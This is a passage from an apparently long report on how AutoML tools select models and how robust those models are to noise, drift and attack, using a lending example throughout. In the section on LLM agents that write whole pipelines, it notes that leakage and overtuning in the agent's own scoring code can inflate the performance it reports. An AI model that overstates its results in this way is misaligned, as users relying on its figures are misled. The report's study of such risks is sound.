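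The model a user deploys may not be the one the tool tested. According to Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data*, its AutoML service tests one model on held-out data, then trains another on all the data, including the test rows, to make the real predictions. The extra data probably help on average, and they include the most recent cases if the data were split by time, but the deployed model itself is untested. D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models from the same training procedure can be equally accurate on familiar data and behave differently after a shift. AutoGluon offers a similar final step, and its developers warn that the refitted model is untested.

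### One average for each candidate

Celik and Vanschoren give the standard formula for the search, known as combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation (CASH). Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer or tool fixes before training. In slightly simplified notation, the tool looks for

(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over A and λ of (1/k) · Σᵢ L(A_λ, trainᵢ, selectionᵢ)

Here A is an algorithm or a whole pipeline, λ is its settings, and k is the number of folds. L is the loss when the tool trains A with settings λ on the training part of fold i and scores it on the selection part. The tool averages the k losses for each combination of A and λ and keeps the combination with the lowest average.

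That average is all the search knows about a candidate. If the folds are random, it weights each type of applicant by its share of the old loans, so for the lender it is 0.8 times the error on salaried applicants plus 0.2 times the error on self-employed ones. Suppose the search has come down to two candidates:

| | Error on salaried | Error on self-employed | Average at 80/20 | Average at 50/50 |
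|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 5% | 25% | 9.0% | 15% |
| Candidate B | 8% | 14% | 9.2% | 11% |

The search takes A. If the two types of applicant become equally common, A errs on 15% of applicants and B on only 11%.

If s is the self-employed share, A's error is (5 + 20s)% and B's is (8 + 6s)%. The two are equal when s is 3/14, or about 21.4%. A is more accurate at the current share of 20%, but an increase of 1.5 percentage points would make B more accurate.

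Suppose the lender thinks that next year's mix will be either the old one or half and half. Choosing B adds 0.2 points of error in the first case and removes 4 points in the second. B therefore has the lower expected error if the probability of the second case is more than 0.2/4.2, or about 5%. The tool can't do this calculation because it hasn't been given that probability and because its average merges the two groups' errors.

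If the candidate models keep the same ranking after a shift, as they did in most of Miller and colleagues' experiments, the search still picks the best one, but the tool cannot determine whether the ranking will hold.

According to Celik and Vanschoren, AutoML systems assume that past evaluations will always represent new data. AutoGluon now has an optional mode that skips those evaluations. It trains every model on all the rows, combines the models with weights the user sets in advance, and scores none of them. The mode is meant for tabular foundation models, which need no selection data for training. A lender that used it would need its own test data to measure the model's accuracy.

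### Overtuning

Chance also affects the choice between A and B. When AutoGluon holds out rows from a table of 250,000, it holds out 1% by default, or 2,500. If A and B disagree on 6% of loans, the standard error of their score difference on 2,500 loans is about 0.5 points, more than twice the true difference. A would come first in about two searches out of three and B in the rest.

A search that tries many candidates can end with a worse model than it started with, because a worse model can get a better score by luck. Schneider and colleagues (2025) call this overtuning, meaning overfitting to the selection data. Suppose the lender's tool starts with a model that has a true error rate of 9.0% and the same error rate on the 1,000 loans used for selection. The tool then tries 200 other settings, all with a true error rate of 9.5%. An error rate measured on 1,000 loans has a standard error of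 about 0.9 percentage points, so if the scores vary independently, the luckiest of the 200 will typically score about 7%. The tool would then choose a model that is half a point worse than the original and report an error rate 2.5 points too low.

Real candidates tend to make mistakes on the same loans, so their scores differ less by luck than in this example. But the risk of choosing a candidate that was only lucky grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the amount of selection data. With 100,000 selection loans, the standard error would be about 0.09 points and the luckiest of the 200 candidates would score about 9.2%, so the tool would normally keep the original.

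Tool developers take overtuning seriously. AutoGluon's warn that the software may overfit to the data it tunes on, and tell users to judge the final model on separate test data. MLJAR's note that a larger search does not guarantee a better test score. For tables of under 20,000 rows, MLJAR's most thorough mode uses nested validation:

1. Divide the rows into eight outer folds and set one aside.
2. Split the remaining rows again, and use the inner selection rows to compare settings.
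3. Retrain with each candidate's settings on all the rows outside the outer fold.
4. Score the retrained model on the outer fold, and repeat for the other seven.

MLJAR then compares settings on different rows from those it uses to compare models. It still uses the outer scores to choose models for the ensemble, so the user needs a further test set for an unbiased estimate. To save time, MLJAR tries only one of the eight possible inner splits for each outer fold.

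None of these defences helps the tool choose between A and B after the mix changes, because all the rows come from the old loans. With ten million of these rows, the tool would avoid overtuning and pick A almost every time.

Microsoft's *Task Oriented AutoML*, the guide to an open-source tool called FLAML, has an example that a user could easily mistake for a robustness test. It shows how to write a custom score that adds a penalty for the gap between the loss on selection data and the loss on training data:

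score = 1.5 × selection loss − 0.5 × training loss

A model with a selection loss of 0.40 and a training loss of 0.30 would score 0.45. The penalty discourages models that memorise the training data. But if the training and selection sets are random samples of one table, the gap between the two losses is a poor guide to how the model will perform on next year's applicants.

### Making the two parts of the data more alike

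Tan and Grellois (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train—Test Splitting Methods*, argue that a random split can leave the training and test data too different, which makes an AutoML tool's scores unreliable. Their method starts with a split that keeps the share of each outcome equal in both parts, then swaps rows between the parts whenever a swap makes them more alike. They measure similarity with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two datasets computed from all the columns together.

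One study compared a new way of splitting data with five existing ones on 15 public datasets, using the AutoML tool PyCaret. On the study's similarity scale of 0 to 100%, random splits averaged 78.9% and the new method 89.0%. The models' average F1 score was 0.860 with random splits and 0.874 with the new method.

The similarity scores don't show that the random splits were faulty. Each score is exp(−max(z, 0)), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the MMD exceeds its average under random reshuffling. When both parts come from one population, z should roughly follow a bell curve around zero, which gives an average score of about 76%. The random splits scored slightly higher.

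The F1 scores are hard to compare because Tan and Grellois tested each method's models on different rows, so a higher score may only mean that those rows were easier. They also used a single random seed, and some test sets were tiny. On the iris dataset, F1 was 1.000 with a random split and 0.911 with the new method, a difference of four flowers out of 45.

The new method reportedly raised average F1 by 0.044 on the datasets where random splits had scored below 0.85, and lowered it by 0.011 on the others. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, because the datasets were grouped by their random-split scores, and luck made some of those scores too low or too high.

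Matching the two parts of the data is the wrong aim for a lender that expects its applicants to change, because swapping rows until the parts match would remove the difference that a temporal or grouped split is meant to create.

### What the tools do by default

The current documentation of several widely used tools shows how much they leave to the user. The table covers four open-source tools and Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Azure details come from Microsoft's *Configure training, validation, cross-validation, and test data in automated machine learning*, which describes an older version of the software that was due to lose support in June 2026.

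| Tool | Default selection data | How to get a time or group split | Other help with changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | Random rows, or cross-validation | One setting, off by default | A separate shift detector, documented for version 0.7 |
| *H2O AutoML* | Random 5-fold cross-validation | User adds a column of fold numbers | A drift test in a separate product |
| FLAML (Microsoft) | Shuffled 10% of rows, or 5-fold cross-validation | One setting, off by default | User can write a custom score |
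| MLJAR | Shuffled 25% of rows, or cross-validation | User supplies the splits | Advice not to rely on shuffled rows |
| Google Cloud | Random 10% of rows | User names a time column or marks each row | Advice on when to change the split |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 10% of rows, or 3 or 10 folds | User adds columns that mark the folds | Separate drift monitors |

For ordinary classification and regression, all six use a general-purpose split unless the user asks for something else. Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot is similar. By default, it uses 20% of the training data for validation (AWS, *AutoMLDataSplitConfig*), and it switches to cross-validation for small tables. One of its modes uses AutoGluon to train the models (AWS, *Training modes and algorithm support*).

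The guides to the four open-source tools describe no ready-made test of how well a candidate model performs with damaged inputs, a missing column or a different mix of cases. AutoGluon and MLJAR can discard unhelpful columns and H2O AutoML can rebalance the outcome classes, but these options are part of building the model and do not test its robustness. A user could build a robustness test in FLAML, which accepts any score the user can program and can reject candidates that break a limit on a second measure. But the lender would have to know before starting the search that it needed such a test.

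Most existing checks are not part of the search. AutoGluon's *Components* describes a detector that tests whether the inputs in two tables differ and identifies the columns that changed most, but the main training function doesn't run it. H2O's test, described in *Drift detection*, compares two datasets from different times and gives each column a PSI. Microsoft's Azure monitors compare new data with a baseline and can send alerts, once the user has set them up on data with a date column. All of these look for changes in the data, which need not harm the model, as the earlier lender examples showed.

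H2O's commercial tool, Driverless AI, is a partial exception. According to *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, it trains a model to tell the training, selection and test data apart, and notifies the user if that model is very accurate. It can then drop the columns that changed most. The user still has to supply test data from after the change, and dropping a column just because it has shifted can make predictions worse. If the lender's applicants went from 20% to 50% self-employed, employment type would be among the columns that changed most, but the lender's model would still need it because it explains much of the difference in risk between applicants.

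### Reasons for the neglect

One explanation is that a tool can't test a model against changes that nobody has described. The lender's table has no column for its plan to open in a new region. Google recommends its default random split only for data that don't change over time and that resemble the data in production. If a model will serve stores absent from the training data, Google tells users to put different stores in each part of the split, but users who don't know that this matters won't do it.

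Some tests don't require predicting how conditions will change, so this is only a partial explanation. Any lender's data feeds can fail, for example, so a tool could test the model with each column removed in turn. It could also detect a date column, try a temporal split alongside the random one and report both scores. Google and FLAML already split data by time when the user specifies a forecasting task.

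AutoML tools can also let users choose which groups to check, as MLJAR does by letting them name sensitive columns, such as sex, and then measuring how fairly its models treat the groups. If the tool reported each group's error, a lender could name employment type in the same way and get the information it needs to choose between A and B.

Robustness is easy to leave out because users of these tools typically supply one table and accept the default performance measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, both H2O AutoML and FLAML rank models by AUC by default. AUC does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, and in several of the hospital and lending examples these got worse while the ranking of cases held up. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted risks could therefore choose a model using a measure that does not detect the model's most likely failure.

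Developers have little incentive to change this, because tools earn their reputations in comparisons that reward accuracy. *AutoML Benchmark with Shorter Time Constraints and Early Stopping* (Jurado, Gijsbers and Vanschoren, 2025) calls the AutoML Benchmark (AMLB) the de facto standard for new tools on tabular data. AMLB gives each tool one or four hours on each of 104 tasks and compares how well the resulting models predict. Jurado and colleagues ran 11 tools with shorter limits and found that the ranking changed little. They wanted shorter limits partly because some users have to retrain often. Frequent retraining is usually needed because the data changes, but the benchmark doesn't test how well a model performs on changing data between retrainings.

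Benchmarks also shape the tools directly. AutoGluon's developers chose its list of about 100 models by simulating ensembles on past datasets, so the criteria used in those simulations affect every user who picks that list. Celik and Vanschoren noted in 2020 that researchers usually evaluated AutoML on static datasets, though the pair also cited a competition built around concept drift. This evidence is circumstantial because it shows what developers gain from accuracy, not why they made particular decisions.

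The time that robustness tests take is a weaker explanation for their neglect. They leave less time for the search, and developers do accept less rigorous methods to save time. Microsoft's *Best Practices* explains that FLAML by default can put a few rows in both the training and the selection data when one of them would otherwise lack an outcome class, because keeping the two strictly separate is slower.

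But developers accept large increases in computation to improve accuracy. AutoGluon's automatic stacking, in which later models learn from the predictions of earlier ones, can make training take up to 20 times as long. Stacking can also produce misleadingly good scores, and by default AutoGluon's check for this takes a quarter of the time limit whenever it runs. Many robustness tests need little computation by comparison. Scoring a finished model on damaged or reweighted rows requires no training, and a single temporal split takes about as much computation as a random one. A rolling origin takes more because the tool has to train every candidate again at each cutoff.

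The word "robust" can suggest that an AutoML system already handles changing conditions, but it often describes software that runs reliably on any table it receives, or a score that doesn't depend on luck. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot adds automatic cross validation to improve model quality* (2021) promised more "robustness to undesired splits" for tables of fewer than 50,000 rows, which protects users from an unlucky split of their own data. The quality improvement of "up to 35%" in the same announcement is the best case, not a typical one.

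Huang and Huang (2026), in *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization*, argue that most AutoML tools put predictive performance first and pay little attention to robustness. They tested more than 18,000 pipelines on two public health datasets and measured robustness by how much the results varied between random seeds. This measure is useful, especially on small datasets, but a pipeline that gives the same answer with every seed can still be wrong after the data shift.

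### Agents that write the whole pipeline

A newer kind of AutoML replaces the fixed search with an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code. Płoński and Płońska (2026), in *Open-source AutoML projects in 2026*, describe several, including AIDE, Google's MLE-STAR and Microsoft's R&D-Agent. Płoński and Płońska work on MLJAR, which also sells an agent, so their survey is not a neutral comparison. They say these agents read the task description, inspect the files, write and run a training script, fix the errors and try to improve the result. AIDE treats this as a search through possible programs, keeping only the promising ones.

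The agent can change almost every part of the search formula. Its candidates can be any program it can write, rather than a list of algorithms with settings. It also writes the code that splits the data and calculates the score, so a mistake there affects every candidate it compares. For instance, it might build an input from the average default rate of each postcode and include the selection loans in that average. The selection score would then improve without the model getting better. Płoński and Płońska advise users to inspect the generated code, design the validation carefully and check for leakage.

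An agent that runs for days can also try far more candidates than an hour-long search, which increases the risk of overtuning. The best defence is a test set that the agent never sees. The benchmark MLE-bench, which Płoński and Płońska credit with making these agents measurable, uses tasks in the style of Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site where organisers keep the test outcomes hidden. The gap between an agent's own estimate of its score and its score on the hidden outcomes shows how much leakage and overtuning have inflated the estimate.

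A small gap between the reported error and the error on hidden rows doesn't mean that the agent's model is robust. If the hidden rows are a random sample of the same table, they test the model on the same mix of cases as the agent's selection data. An agent choosing between candidates A and B could report an error rate of 9.0%, get 9.0% on the hidden loans, and still have picked the worse model for a lender whose applicants are about to change.

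Unlike the older tools, agents can use a written task description. A lender could write that it will use the model next year in a new region, and an agent could respond by holding out the latest loans or an existing region. H2O AutoML and the other tools in the table have no place to enter this information. An agent that receives only the data and a target score has no more information about the future than those tools do.

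## How AutoML-built models perform under noise, drift and attack

An AutoML search that optimizes only for accuracy can still find a robust model, but only a few studies have tested AutoML tools directly under changed conditions. Most date from 2018 to 2022, and the tools have changed a lot since then, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current versions perform.

### Noisy and rotated images

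In *Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems*, Halvari, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2020) tested three open-source tools. TPOT evolves pipelines of standard algorithms by genetic programming, H2O AutoML combines many models in an ensemble, and AutoKeras searches for a neural network. The tools had between 15 minutes and six hours to learn to sort small images into ten classes. The images came from two datasets, one of 1,797 handwritten digits and one of 70,000 pictures of clothing. The researchers then added random noise to the test images or rotated them by random angles.

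The table shows accuracy on the clothing images, where guessing would score 0.10. The standard deviation of the noise was 40% of the range of pixel values. AutoKeras appears three times because the team ran it on ordinary processors, on a graphics processor (GPU), and on a GPU with augmentation, which adds randomly cropped, flipped and partly blanked copies of the training images.

| Tool | Trained on clean, tested on clean | Trained on clean, tested on noisy | Trained on noisy, tested on clean | Trained on noisy, tested on noisy |
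|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoKeras, GPU, augmentation | 0.945 | 0.159 | 0.744 | 0.851 |
| AutoKeras, GPU | 0.925 | 0.283 | 0.833 | 0.812 |
| AutoKeras | 0.914 | 0.205 | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| H2O | 0.905 | 0.449 | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| TPOT | 0.882 | 0.492 | 0.801 | 0.782 |

Among the models trained on clean images, noise almost reversed the ranking. The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.9, although three of the five rows are versions of one tool. The most accurate model on clean images was the worst on noisy ones. Rotation hurt all the tools about equally, leaving accuracies between 0.23 and 0.28.

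Training on noisy images raised TPOT's accuracy on noisy clothing images from 0.492 to 0.782, but lowered it on clean ones from 0.882 to 0.801. But the training noise had the same type and strength as the test noise, which a developer would rarely know in advance. AutoKeras with augmentation was less accurate on images with either more or less noise than it had trained on. On the small digits dataset, training on noisy images lowered TPOT's accuracy on noisy digits from 0.887 to 0.838.

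A longer search did not always produce a more robust model. In short runs, H2O sometimes finished only its XGBoost models and returned one of them. Halvari and colleagues found that these single models handled heavy noise better than the large ensembles from longer runs. On clean images, H2O's accuracy rose only from 0.902 after an hour and a half to 0.905 after six hours.

These results don't isolate the effect of automation, because the study tested no hand-built model on the damaged images and neural networks are known to be sensitive to this kind of noise, whoever designs them. Each figure is also the best of several runs with different time limits, which makes every tool look better.

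### Misspelt and inconsistent categories

Tables usually contain a different kind of noise. The lender's employment column might include "nurse", "nurses" and "Nurse (NHS)". A simple encoding gives each distinct entry its own column of zeros and ones, so "nurse" and "nurses" are as unrelated as "nurse" and "waiter". Newer encodings compare spelling. One splits each entry into overlapping groups of three letters. "Nurse" gives *nur*, *urs* and *rse*, and "nurses" gives the same three plus *ses*. They share three of four distinct groups, so their similarity is 0.75.

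Bueno and Vanschoren (2026), in *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data*, tested GAMA, an open-source AutoML tool that uses genetic programming, for an hour on each of seven messy datasets. On its own, GAMA produced no model for two of them. When Bueno and Vanschoren first re-encoded the most predictive categorical column by the spelling of its values, GAMA produced a model for all seven. On a survey dataset called Midwest, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.68, a gain too large to be chance on about 500 test rows.

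Reported performance improved with the new encoding, but not on every dataset. On road safety records, accuracy stayed at 0.60 while the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.47 to 1.05. Giving each of the three classes a probability of one third would score 1.10, so the model's probabilities were almost worthless. GAMA was optimising for accuracy, so its search didn't take this into account. Accuracy on two other datasets was perfect with and without the encoding. With hundreds of thousands of real records, that usually means a column reveals the outcome.

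The study used one tool, GAMA, and one split per dataset. Its newest references are from 2022, so the version of GAMA may be several years old. Because the training and test data were equally messy, the study tested whether a tool can build a model from bad records, but not whether a model trained on good records still performs well when the records get worse.

### Early experiments on drifting data

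Madrid, Escalante and colleagues (*Towards AutoML in the presence of Drift*, 2019) made one of the first attempts to help an AutoML tool cope with drift. They used auto-sklearn, which searches for models by Bayesian optimisation and combines the best ones in a weighted ensemble. The data arrived in batches. For each batch, the system made predictions, received the true outcomes, and ran a drift detector on its mistakes. If the detector signalled drift, the system adapted before the next batch.

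They compared an unchanged model with three of these adaptations. One replaced the ensemble with a new one fitted to all the data so far. The other two kept the old models and recalculated their weights in the ensemble, using either all the data or only the latest batch. The upper four rows of the table show average accuracy. The lower three show normalised AUC on anonymised click data from an earlier competition, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score.

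| Data | Unchanged | Replaced | New weights, all data | New weights, latest batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 67.2% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| Poker hands | 68.0% | 90.4% | 76.9% | 67.5% |
| Chess games | 38.2% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| Artificial reversals | 54.1% | 78.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Clicks, RH | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.370 | 0.270 |
| Clicks, RI | 0.299 | 0.092 | 0.199 | 0.450 |
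| Clicks, RL | 0.340 | 0.478 | 0.212 | 0.405 |

In the artificial data, the rule reversed at each drift point, so cases that had belonged to one class now belonged to the other. Every model in the ensemble had learned the old rule, and no set of weights could make the ensemble follow the new one.

Replacement was best on all four upper datasets, but it was also the slowest method, and on the RI click dataset it did much worse than changing nothing. Each of the three click datasets had a different winner. On two more datasets, the detector never raised an alarm, so every version gave identical results. Madrid and colleagues compared only versions of auto-sklearn, so they showed that updating usually helps, but not how an AutoML system would compare with one built by an expert.

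*AutoML @ NeurIPS 2018 challenge* (Escalante, Tu and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference that came closer to that comparison. More than 300 participants submitted programs that had to build and update models without human help. The ten datasets came from business uses such as online advertising. Five were public, with between 1.5 and 17 million rows each, and the other five stayed hidden until the final scoring. Each program predicted a block of data, received the outcomes, and moved on to the next block. The score was the AUC averaged over all the blocks. The time limit for an entire public dataset ranged from ten minutes to an hour, and a program that exceeded it was disqualified.

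According to Celik and Vanschoren, existing AutoML approaches failed to adapt within the time limits and lost to methods that learn incrementally, especially gradient boosting with clever preprocessing. The winning programs were also automated, since they had to run unaided on data their designers had never seen. Their designers' advantage was knowing that the data would drift and that time would be short.

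### Six responses to drift

In a 2020 study, Celik and Vanschoren compared ways of adapting auto-sklearn, H2O and GAMA, three tools that search differently. Each tool built a model on the first batch of data and then followed one of six strategies.

| Strategy | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Train once | Never | Keeps the original model |
| Update | After a drift alarm | Continues training the existing models on recent data |
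| Retrain | After a drift alarm | Keeps the chosen algorithms and settings, but fits them from scratch to recent data |
| Warm start | After a drift alarm | Searches again, starting from the best earlier pipelines |
| Restart | After a drift alarm | Searches again from scratch |
| Periodic restart | At fixed intervals | Searches again from scratch, without a drift detector |

Updating or retraining a model after drift makes sense if the original choice of algorithm and settings is still good and only the fitted model is out of date. A warm start makes sense if the best new pipeline resembles the old ones. A restart requires neither condition.

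The team used four real data streams: flight delays, electricity prices, film descriptions and readings from vehicle sensors. They also generated 15 artificial streams of 500,000 rows with abrupt, gradual or mixed drift of various sizes. Data arrived in batches of 1,000 rows, or about 20,000 for periodic restarts. The models trained on the latest three batches, and each search had a one-hour limit.

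The table shows which strategies worked on the artificial streams with the largest abrupt and gradual drift.

| Drift | GAMA | auto-sklearn | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Warm start or retrain, with restart slower | Restart | Warm start only |
| Gradual | Retrain, restart, warm start or update | Retrain, restart or update | Update |

Models trained only once never recovered from abrupt drift and did poorly under gradual drift. Periodic restarts worked for GAMA and auto-sklearn after abrupt drift, but lagged behind gradual drift. When the data had both kinds of drift, restarting after each drift alarm did best overall.

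The tools differed more under drift than they usually do on static data. A warm start helped GAMA, which evolves its old pipelines into new ones, but not auto-sklearn, probably because the old results misled the model that guides its search. H2O often failed to recover even after a complete new search. Celik and Vanschoren suspected the linear model that combines H2O's ensemble members. They ruled out the drift detector by replacing it with alarms at fixed points, which barely changed how the strategies compared.

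At least in GAMA, larger abrupt drifts reduced accuracy more, but accuracy recovered faster, probably because a large drift triggers the detector sooner. A small drift could therefore cause more total error if the model stays slightly less accurate for a long time before the detector triggers.

Among the real data streams, the flight-delay data drifts often. Restarting or warm-starting the search generally worked well on it, and retraining or updating the original pipeline was a weak choice. On the small electricity dataset, a new search often made auto-sklearn and H2O worse. Cutting the search time from an hour to as little as a minute usually reduced accuracy only slightly, except on the two datasets with many columns.

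Celik and Vanschoren conclude that adapted AutoML systems match or beat popular online learning methods, but their results on real data are more mixed. The strongest rival was Blast, an ensemble of different algorithms that uses whichever did best on the previous window of data. Blast did particularly well on flight delays, beat every AutoML version on electricity prices, roughly tied on film descriptions, and lost on the vehicle data. The AutoML systems also look better because readers can pick the best strategy for each stream after seeing the results, while a user would have to choose one beforehand. The best choice varied with both the tool and the drift.

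The experiments also gave the systems the true outcomes immediately after each batch. That is realistic for electricity prices, which are known within the hour, but not for the lender's loans. With loans, every strategy that waits for an alarm would start late and then train on loans that were already a year old.

### Searching among models that learn continuously

The tools in that study were built for fixed tables, and most of their algorithms can't learn from new data without starting again. Celik, Singh and Vanschoren (2022), in *Online AutoML*, extended GAMA to search among algorithms designed to learn from a stream. These include adaptive forests and other ensembles that monitor their own mistakes. At each step t, the search looks for

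(A\*, λ\*)ₜ = argmin over A and λ of L(A_λ, batch t−1, batch t)

This is the standard search formula, except that each candidate trains on one batch and predicts the next, instead of being averaged over folds. The system also keeps a backup ensemble and a store of earlier models so that it can react quickly when its current pipeline fails.

On real and artificial streams, Celik and colleagues found that the system outperformed popular online learning algorithms and that redesigning the pipeline as the data changed helped. ChaCha, an earlier system built on Microsoft's FLAML, tuned the settings of only one online algorithm at a time. The newer system handles only classification and was tested mainly on large drifts. It also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction.

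### Eight tools on cybersecurity data

Attackers change their methods constantly, so cybersecurity should be a demanding test for AutoML. In *AutoML in Cybersecurity*, Saad, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight tools on 11 public datasets covering malware, network intrusion, phishing and spam. They used default or recommended settings and allowed up to two days per run. Unless a dataset came with its own split, they trained on 75% of the data and tested on the rest.

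They scored the tools by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions in each class. It equals the accuracy a model would have if label shift made the classes equally common. On a dataset of botnet traffic, AutoGluon and FLAML were both 99.99% accurate, but their balanced accuracies were 0.778 and 0.974, so AutoGluon would be much less accurate than FLAML if the classes were equally common. These figures imply that the rarer class made up about two records in 10,000, so the estimates may rest on few cases.

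One dataset, of Android malware, did contain a planted shift. Saad and colleagues included kinds of malware in the test data that were absent from training. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.51 for FLAML, close to guessing, to a perfect 1.00 for AutoGluon. One tool did not finish.

The perfect score came from a timestamp column, which AutoGluon had converted to a number. Malicious and harmless samples had presumably been collected at different times, so a record's timestamp revealed its class, even for unfamiliar malware. The model would have lost its perfect score on new traffic. When the researchers removed the column, AutoGluon's accuracy fell to 86.9%, which was still the best result on that dataset.

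Saad and colleagues did not score the tools on an unshifted version of the same data, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy came from the new kinds of malware. Their other tests used no later data, and they base their warnings about model drift on earlier literature rather than measurements. A tool's results on other datasets also did not reliably predict its result on this one. FLAML had the highest balanced accuracy of the eight tools on EMBER, another malware dataset, but the lowest on this one.

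### Attacks on automatically designed networks

Research on deliberate attacks has mostly examined neural architecture search, a branch of AutoML that designs the structure of a neural network. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from ten such methods with seven well-known hand-designed networks on three sets of small images. The automatically designed networks were slightly more accurate on the CIFAR-10 photographs, at 96.7% to 97.2% against 95.1% to 96.8%. But they were generally easier to attack, whether the attack altered the inputs, corrupted the training data, copied the model, or worked out whose data it was trained on.

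One of these tests is relevant even without an attacker, because careless record-keeping can also mislabel training data. The team gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training data in CIFAR-100, a version of the photographs with 100 classes, and the automatically designed networks lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones.

Pang and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from how the search saves time. Fully training every candidate would take too long, so most methods train each one briefly and keep those that learn fastest. Networks that learn quickly tend to respond smoothly and predictably to small changes, which makes it easier for an attacker to find a harmful change. They also fit wrong labels more readily. If this explanation is right, a search that selected candidates differently could avoid the weakness.

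*On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that automatically designed networks resisted simple attacks better than hand-designed ones on small image datasets. Hand-designed networks did better against strong attacks, and against every attack on the much larger ImageNet collection. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) compared many networks from one search space, all with the same number of parameters, and found that their average accuracy under attack ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Optimising the search for accuracy under one simple attack produced networks that also resisted other attacks better but lost some ordinary accuracy.

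Training also affects robustness. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, made some of the automatically designed networks in Pang and colleagues' study about as robust as the hand-designed ones, but others remained less robust. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) trained a set of candidate networks this way and still found accuracies between 40% and 70% under a standard attack. A network that looks robust after ordinary training may not be the best choice after adversarial training.

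These findings may not apply to tabular data. Saad and colleagues cite Pang and colleagues to warn that automatically built models are easier to probe and copy, but the tools Saad and colleagues studied mostly returned decision trees and ensembles, which Pang and colleagues did not test.

### Worse than expert work, or untested

Only the research on attacks gives direct evidence that automated design can produce less robust models than human design, and it covers a few kinds of image network. The noise and drift studies mostly compare AutoML tools with each other or with their own earlier versions. Blast and the other baselines in the drift experiments were ready-made algorithms, not models that an expert had built for the task.

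Medical researchers have compared automated and hand-built models more often, because clinicians without programming experience can use the tools. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, several studies of eye images found that code-free models matched or beat custom-built ones. But a good score on images like the training images is weak evidence that a model will work well at a new hospital.

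Some studies test AutoML models on outside data. In *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology*, the best of three no-code tools classified 75.3% of the internal test images correctly, compared with 67.3% for an earlier model. The other two tools did about as well as the earlier model. The best tool's model scored between 73.0% and 80.2% on four external datasets, close to or above its internal result. Such tests are rare. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a review of diabetes prediction, found external or prospective tests in only a small subset of studies, and performance sometimes declined in those tests.

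A control experiment shows why outside data matter when a tool estimates the accuracy of its own models. *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images* describes two commercial platforms trained on deliberately meaningless labels, which recorded whether each sample's reference number was odd or even. Both platforms predicted an accuracy of about 80%, but the real accuracy on separate images was much lower. The platforms' estimates were reliable with several hundred training images but too high with few.

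AutoML-built models can fail badly under noise and drift, as hand-built models can, but hardly anyone has tested both under the same shift. The evidence therefore doesn't show that AutoML is generally less robust than expert practice. Such a test would be simple to set up with loans. An AutoML tool and several analysts could receive the same loans from 2013, time limit and description of how the lender will use the model, and then be scored on loans from 2016. The test needs several analysts because one unusually weak or skilled analyst could skew the comparison. Some of them should also be allowed to use the tool, since a bank is more likely to give its analysts AutoML than to replace them with it.

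## Building robustness into the automated search

An AutoML tool returns the candidate with the best score, so a user who wants the search to favour robust models has to change how it scores them. The lender could select candidates using different data, weight its old loans towards the applicants it expects, add deliberately damaged files, or use a second measure besides accuracy. Most of these changes need little extra computation, but they require some idea of what the future will look like, and the evidence that they work is mixed.

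### Declaring a time or group structure

The most direct change is to score candidates on temporal or grouped splits. AutoGluon had an experimental option for custom folds, but it had no effect when the tool used a single held-out set. The release notes for the 2026 version, *Version 1.6.0*, describe a fuller option called `validation_structure`. The user names a column that identifies groups, such as a borrower number, or one that holds the time. AutoGluon then keeps each borrower's loans in one fold, or splits the loans into consecutive periods, and uses the same folds for every model.

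The release notes describe the option as validating "strictly forward in time". According to AutoGluon's reference page, this is true when the tool sets aside one block of recent rows. With cross-validation, however, the tool by default leaves out one period at a time and trains on all the others, including later ones. A second setting restricts training to earlier periods. The table shows both versions for a lender with loans from four years.

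| Loans used for scoring | Default: trains on | Forward-only: trains on |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014, 2015, 2016 | Not scored |
| 2014 | 2013, 2015, 2016 | 2013 |
| 2015 | 2013, 2014, 2016 | 2013, 2014 |
| 2016 | 2013, 2014, 2015 | 2013, 2014, 2015 |

The forward-only version is closer to real use, but its early models learn from few loans. It also rules out stacking, because the oldest loans never receive the held-out predictions that stacking needs.

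The declared date column stays in the table as an input. This does little harm with forward-only folds, because every scored loan is newer than the training loans and a candidate that relies on the date will probably score badly. Under the default, the 2014 and 2015 loans have dates inside the training range, so only the first and last folds can expose that reliance.

AutoGluon can't split data by both a time column and a group column, so a lender with returning borrowers has to choose one. Its built-in settings also can't leave a gap between training and validation data for outcomes that arrive late. A lender that waits 12 months to see who defaults would have to supply its own splitting code, which AutoGluon accepts.

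Once the user names a time column, Google Cloud's tool trains models on the earliest rows, selects among them on the next and tests on the latest. The column affects only the split, and the models still treat the rows as independent draws from one distribution.

A temporal split changes the lender's choice only if the lender's applicants have already begun to change. If the self-employed made up 25% of the latest block, candidate A from the earlier example would be wrong on 10% of the block and candidate B on 9.5%, so the search would choose B. If they still made up 20%, it would choose A.

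### Evidence from BeyondArena

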